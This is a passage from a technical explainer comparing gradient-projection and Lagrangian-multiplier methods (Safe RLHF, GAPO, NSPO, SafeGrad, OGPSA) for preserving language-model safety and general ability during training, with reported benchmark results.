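Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, gave harmful responses to 53.08 per cent of the researchers' test prompts before training and 2.45 per cent after three rounds. Each round used new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts designed to expose weaknesses, so the multiplier wasn't the only cause.

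Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The learned multiplier balanced the two objectives better than any of them, according to comparisons by GPT-4. But only two of the seven, 1 and 2, avoided sacrificing one objective for the other, so a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked as well.

### Does MGDA improve on the multiplier?

In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the multiplier with a version of MGDA, which takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$. They trained Mistral-7B using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The table shows average scores on one test set, with harmlessness defined as the negative of cost.

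| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Fast RL, which adjusts reward weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| Plain MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

GAPO scored higher than Safe RLHF on both objectives, but Safe RLHF is designed to raise reward while keeping the average cost within a limit, whereas GAPO has no limit and continues to optimize both scores. The starting model already met Safe RLHF's limit of zero on average, even though the cost model classed 31 per cent of its responses as harmful. Li and colleagues suspect that the multiplier therefore fell quickly and left little pressure to improve safety. A stricter limit would have maintained that pressure.

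The best version of GAPO, with $p=1$, also needs no conflict calculation. It scales both gradients to length 1, and the shortest weighted average of two such vectors is always their midpoint. With two objectives, GAPO therefore adds the normalised gradients with equal weights, which amounts to a multiplier of $\|g_r\|/\|g_c\|$. Its advantage over plain MGDA must come from the normalisation, much as reward normalisation accounted for most of PCGrad's apparent advantage on robot-arm tasks.

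### Projection inside reinforcement learning

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses projection to protect a language model's general ability during safety training. The method, NSPO, builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. The safety score comes from Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

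NSPO collects the inputs that each layer receives on 1,000 general examples and stacks them as the columns of a matrix $K$. If a layer has weights $W$, its outputs on these examples are $WK$. A change $\Delta$ to the weights leaves the outputs alone when $\Delta K=0$, because

$$(W+\Delta)K=WK .$$

NSPO therefore projects the safety gradient onto the changes that satisfy this condition. If the general examples used only the first coordinate of a layer's input, safety training could change only the weights on the other coordinates. Real inputs use almost every coordinate to some extent, so NSPO treats directions in which they vary very little as unused. This makes the protection approximate.

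On Qwen2.5-7B, NSPO cut the attack success rate on HarmBench (the share of harmful requests that succeed) from 13.8 to 0.5 per cent, while accuracy on a mathematics test stayed at about 75 per cent. Safe RLHF raised the attack success rate to 32.3 per cent and cut mathematics accuracy to 44.6 per cent. Safe RLHF is designed to improve safety, so its data or settings were probably a poor fit for this model.

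In a more useful comparison, Niu and colleagues replaced projection with the usual penalty on Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. Without either, GRPO made the model safe but damaged its general ability. The penalty preserved general ability but lost much of the safety gain, while NSPO kept most of both. They used the default penalty weight of 0.1, so a tuned penalty might have done better.

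NSPO doesn't test for conflict. It has no gradient for general ability, and it blocks changes that would improve performance on general tasks as well as those that would harm it. *MCPDisCo* (2026) is closer to PCRPO's joint step. It trains agents with separate rewards for reasoning and action, neither of which measures safety, and projects both gradients when they conflict.

Some methods still use multipliers. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts the Lagrangian method to GRPO, which divides scores by their standard deviation within each group. If we combine reward and cost before dividing, doubling a large multiplier also nearly doubles the standard deviation, so the update barely changes. The paper therefore normalises reward and cost separately before combining them.

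### Protecting safety during supervised fine-tuning

Two other projection methods train the model on stored text, so it doesn't explore by trying out responses and learning from the rewards.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, consider a company that fine-tunes its chatbot on a customer's data, some of which may be harmful. Let $g_u$ be the direction that improves the customer's task fastest and $g_c$ the direction that improves safety fastest, estimated from 100 trusted examples. If the two conflict, SafeGrad projects the task gradient to $g_u^+$ but leaves the safety gradient unchanged:

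$$d=g_u^++\rho\,g_c .$$

Otherwise it uses $g_u+\rho g_c$, where the weight $\rho$ is normally 1. The safety loss measures how far the model's word probabilities on the trusted examples have moved from those of the original chatbot.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using 1,000 examples with varying shares of harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses to harmful prompts, and task accuracy averaged over five harmful shares from 5 to 25 per cent. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the training data, and PTST adds a safety instruction after training.

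| Method | Unsafe, 5% harmful data | Unsafe, 25% harmful data | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 19.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

SafeGrad also had the lowest average harmful score on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at 2.9 and 5.8 per cent.

The conflict that SafeGrad removes is mild. The cosine between the task and safety gradients was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 with 25 per cent harmful data and −0.16 when all the data were harmful. At −0.05, the angle between the gradients is 93 degrees, and projection removes a component 5 per cent as long as the task gradient. With $\rho=1$, the plain sum of the gradients would worsen safety only if the task gradient were more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient.

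That may well happen early in training, because the safety loss and its gradient both start at zero. But much of SafeGrad's benefit comes from the loss itself. With 20 per cent harmful data, 32.7 per cent of SafeInstr's responses were unsafe, compared with 11.7 per cent for SafeGrad with an ordinary supervised safety loss and 4.4 per cent for the full method. Yi and colleagues don't report results for the same loss with a plain weighted sum, so it remains uncertain how much projection contributes, as it does for PCRPO.

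### Protecting general ability during safety training

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, project the safety gradient instead. Their method, OGPSA, applies to supervised fine-tuning and to direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It computes gradients on small sets of general examples, converts them into perpendicular unit vectors $u_1,\dots,u_m$, and removes those directions from the safety gradient:

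$$\tilde g_c=g_c-\sum_{j=1}^m\langle g_c,u_j\rangle\,u_j .$$

The update then leaves performance on each general set unchanged to first order. Like NSPO, OGPSA removes these directions even when they would help.

Sun and colleagues used 10,000 safety examples. In the main DPO setting, they also used 200 general examples for helpfulness and 200 for truthfulness. The table gives scores after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and higher is better on every test. The first two tests measure safety, SimpleQA measures factual knowledge, and IFEval measures how well the model follows instructions.

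| Test | Qwen: start | Qwen: standard | Qwen: OGPSA | Llama: start | Llama: standard | Llama: OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |

OGPSA recovered nearly all the lost instruction-following on Qwen2.5-7B with little change in safety. On Llama3.1-8B it recovered about 60 per cent of the loss but reduced safety somewhat, especially on WildChat.

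The paper summarises its results as an average gain, which makes them look more uniform than they are. The average gain rose from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent on Qwen and from 19.74 to 32.98 per cent on Llama. It is the mean percentage change from the starting model over ten tests, so tests with very low starting scores dominate it. On Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement, although accuracy on that test differed by only 2.5 percentage points. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual scores.

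### Conflict explains only part of the loss of safety

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a chatbot unsafe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing examples with little gradient conflict prevents this. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples, chosen at random or by one of two rankings that favour low conflict. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning, in per cent.

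| Extra safety training beforehand | Random | Low conflict, first ranking | Low conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 6.2 per cent for the first model and zero for the other two. Low-conflict examples produced a lower rate than random ones in five of the six comparisons, by up to 29 percentage points, but the rate still exceeded 50 per cent every time. In the sixth comparison, low-conflict examples did worse than random ones. Conflict therefore affects how much safety a model loses, but a model can lose much of its safety even when conflict is low.

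Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's last layers, which turn its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 per cent of the lost preference for refusing. Training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero, so the model had probably kept most of what it needed to refuse.

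Curvature could connect this account to gradient conflict. Suppose the safety loss is $\tfrac12hz^2$, where $z$ is the model's drift in some sensitive direction and $h$ is the curvature. A well-aligned model starts at $z=0$, where the safety gradient is zero and so can't conflict with another gradient. Any drift still raises the loss, and raises it more when $h$ is larger. After fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues' measure of curvature in part of the final layer was 11.2 times its earlier value for safety, compared with 1.2 times for science questions.

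A ranking made before training can't detect a conflict that appears only after the model has drifted. SafeGrad recomputes the safety gradient at every step, so it can respond to such a conflict. Guo and colleagues' results count against conflict as a full explanation, but they don't test projection during training.

Restricting the update can help even without measuring whether gradients conflict. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, cut the attack success rate from 85.7 to 24.5 per cent for the model with 256 extra safety examples. The rate under LoRA rose to 58.8 per cent with 5,000 fine-tuning examples instead of 100. SafeGrad's experiments also used LoRA.

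### What differs from robot control?

The walker's simulator can count speeding steps exactly, but a chatbot's cost model makes mistakes. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model classified 85.8 per cent of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe, and their crowdworkers agreed on safety only 66.5 per cent of the time. Projection relies on the cost model's estimates, so if the model underrates some kinds of harm, training can favour responses that cause them, just as a robot's policy favours actions whose cost its critic underestimates.

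The number of parameters also makes the angle harder to interpret. Two random directions in a space of a million dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero, so SafeGrad's cosine of −0.05 is much further from zero than chance would explain, even though projection at that angle barely turns the task gradient. One overall angle can also hide local conflict. If the inner product is −2 in one part of the network and 3 in another, the total is 1, which counts as no conflict. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) resolves conflicts separately in each module for this reason. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) found that choosing which attention heads to train, then projecting, gave a better trade-off than projecting across the whole model.

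GRPO estimates gradients from a limited number of responses, so sampling noise remains a problem. *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier projection methods for treating these estimates as exact, and instead models each gradient as a probability distribution.

Computing separate gradients also adds more overhead for language models than it did for PCRPO. SafeGrad used 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning, partly because its safety loss needs a second copy of the model. With the ordinary safety loss, it used about twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning. GAPO saves memory by computing its weights from the last layer's gradients alone, which could miss conflicts in other layers. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) avoids projection during training by selecting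 suitable data beforehand, though Guo and colleagues' results suggest that selection alone may not preserve safety.

Finally, projection protects only what its reference data represent. When Sun and colleagues used only helpfulness data as the reference during DPO, Qwen scored 1.9 per cent on SimpleQA, little better than the 1.6 per cent without projection. With only truthfulness data, it scored 3.2 per cent, close to its original 3.3. The reference gradients also go out of date as the model changes. When the researchers computed them only once, the SimpleQA score fell to 1.5 per cent, and projection no longer protected factual knowledge.
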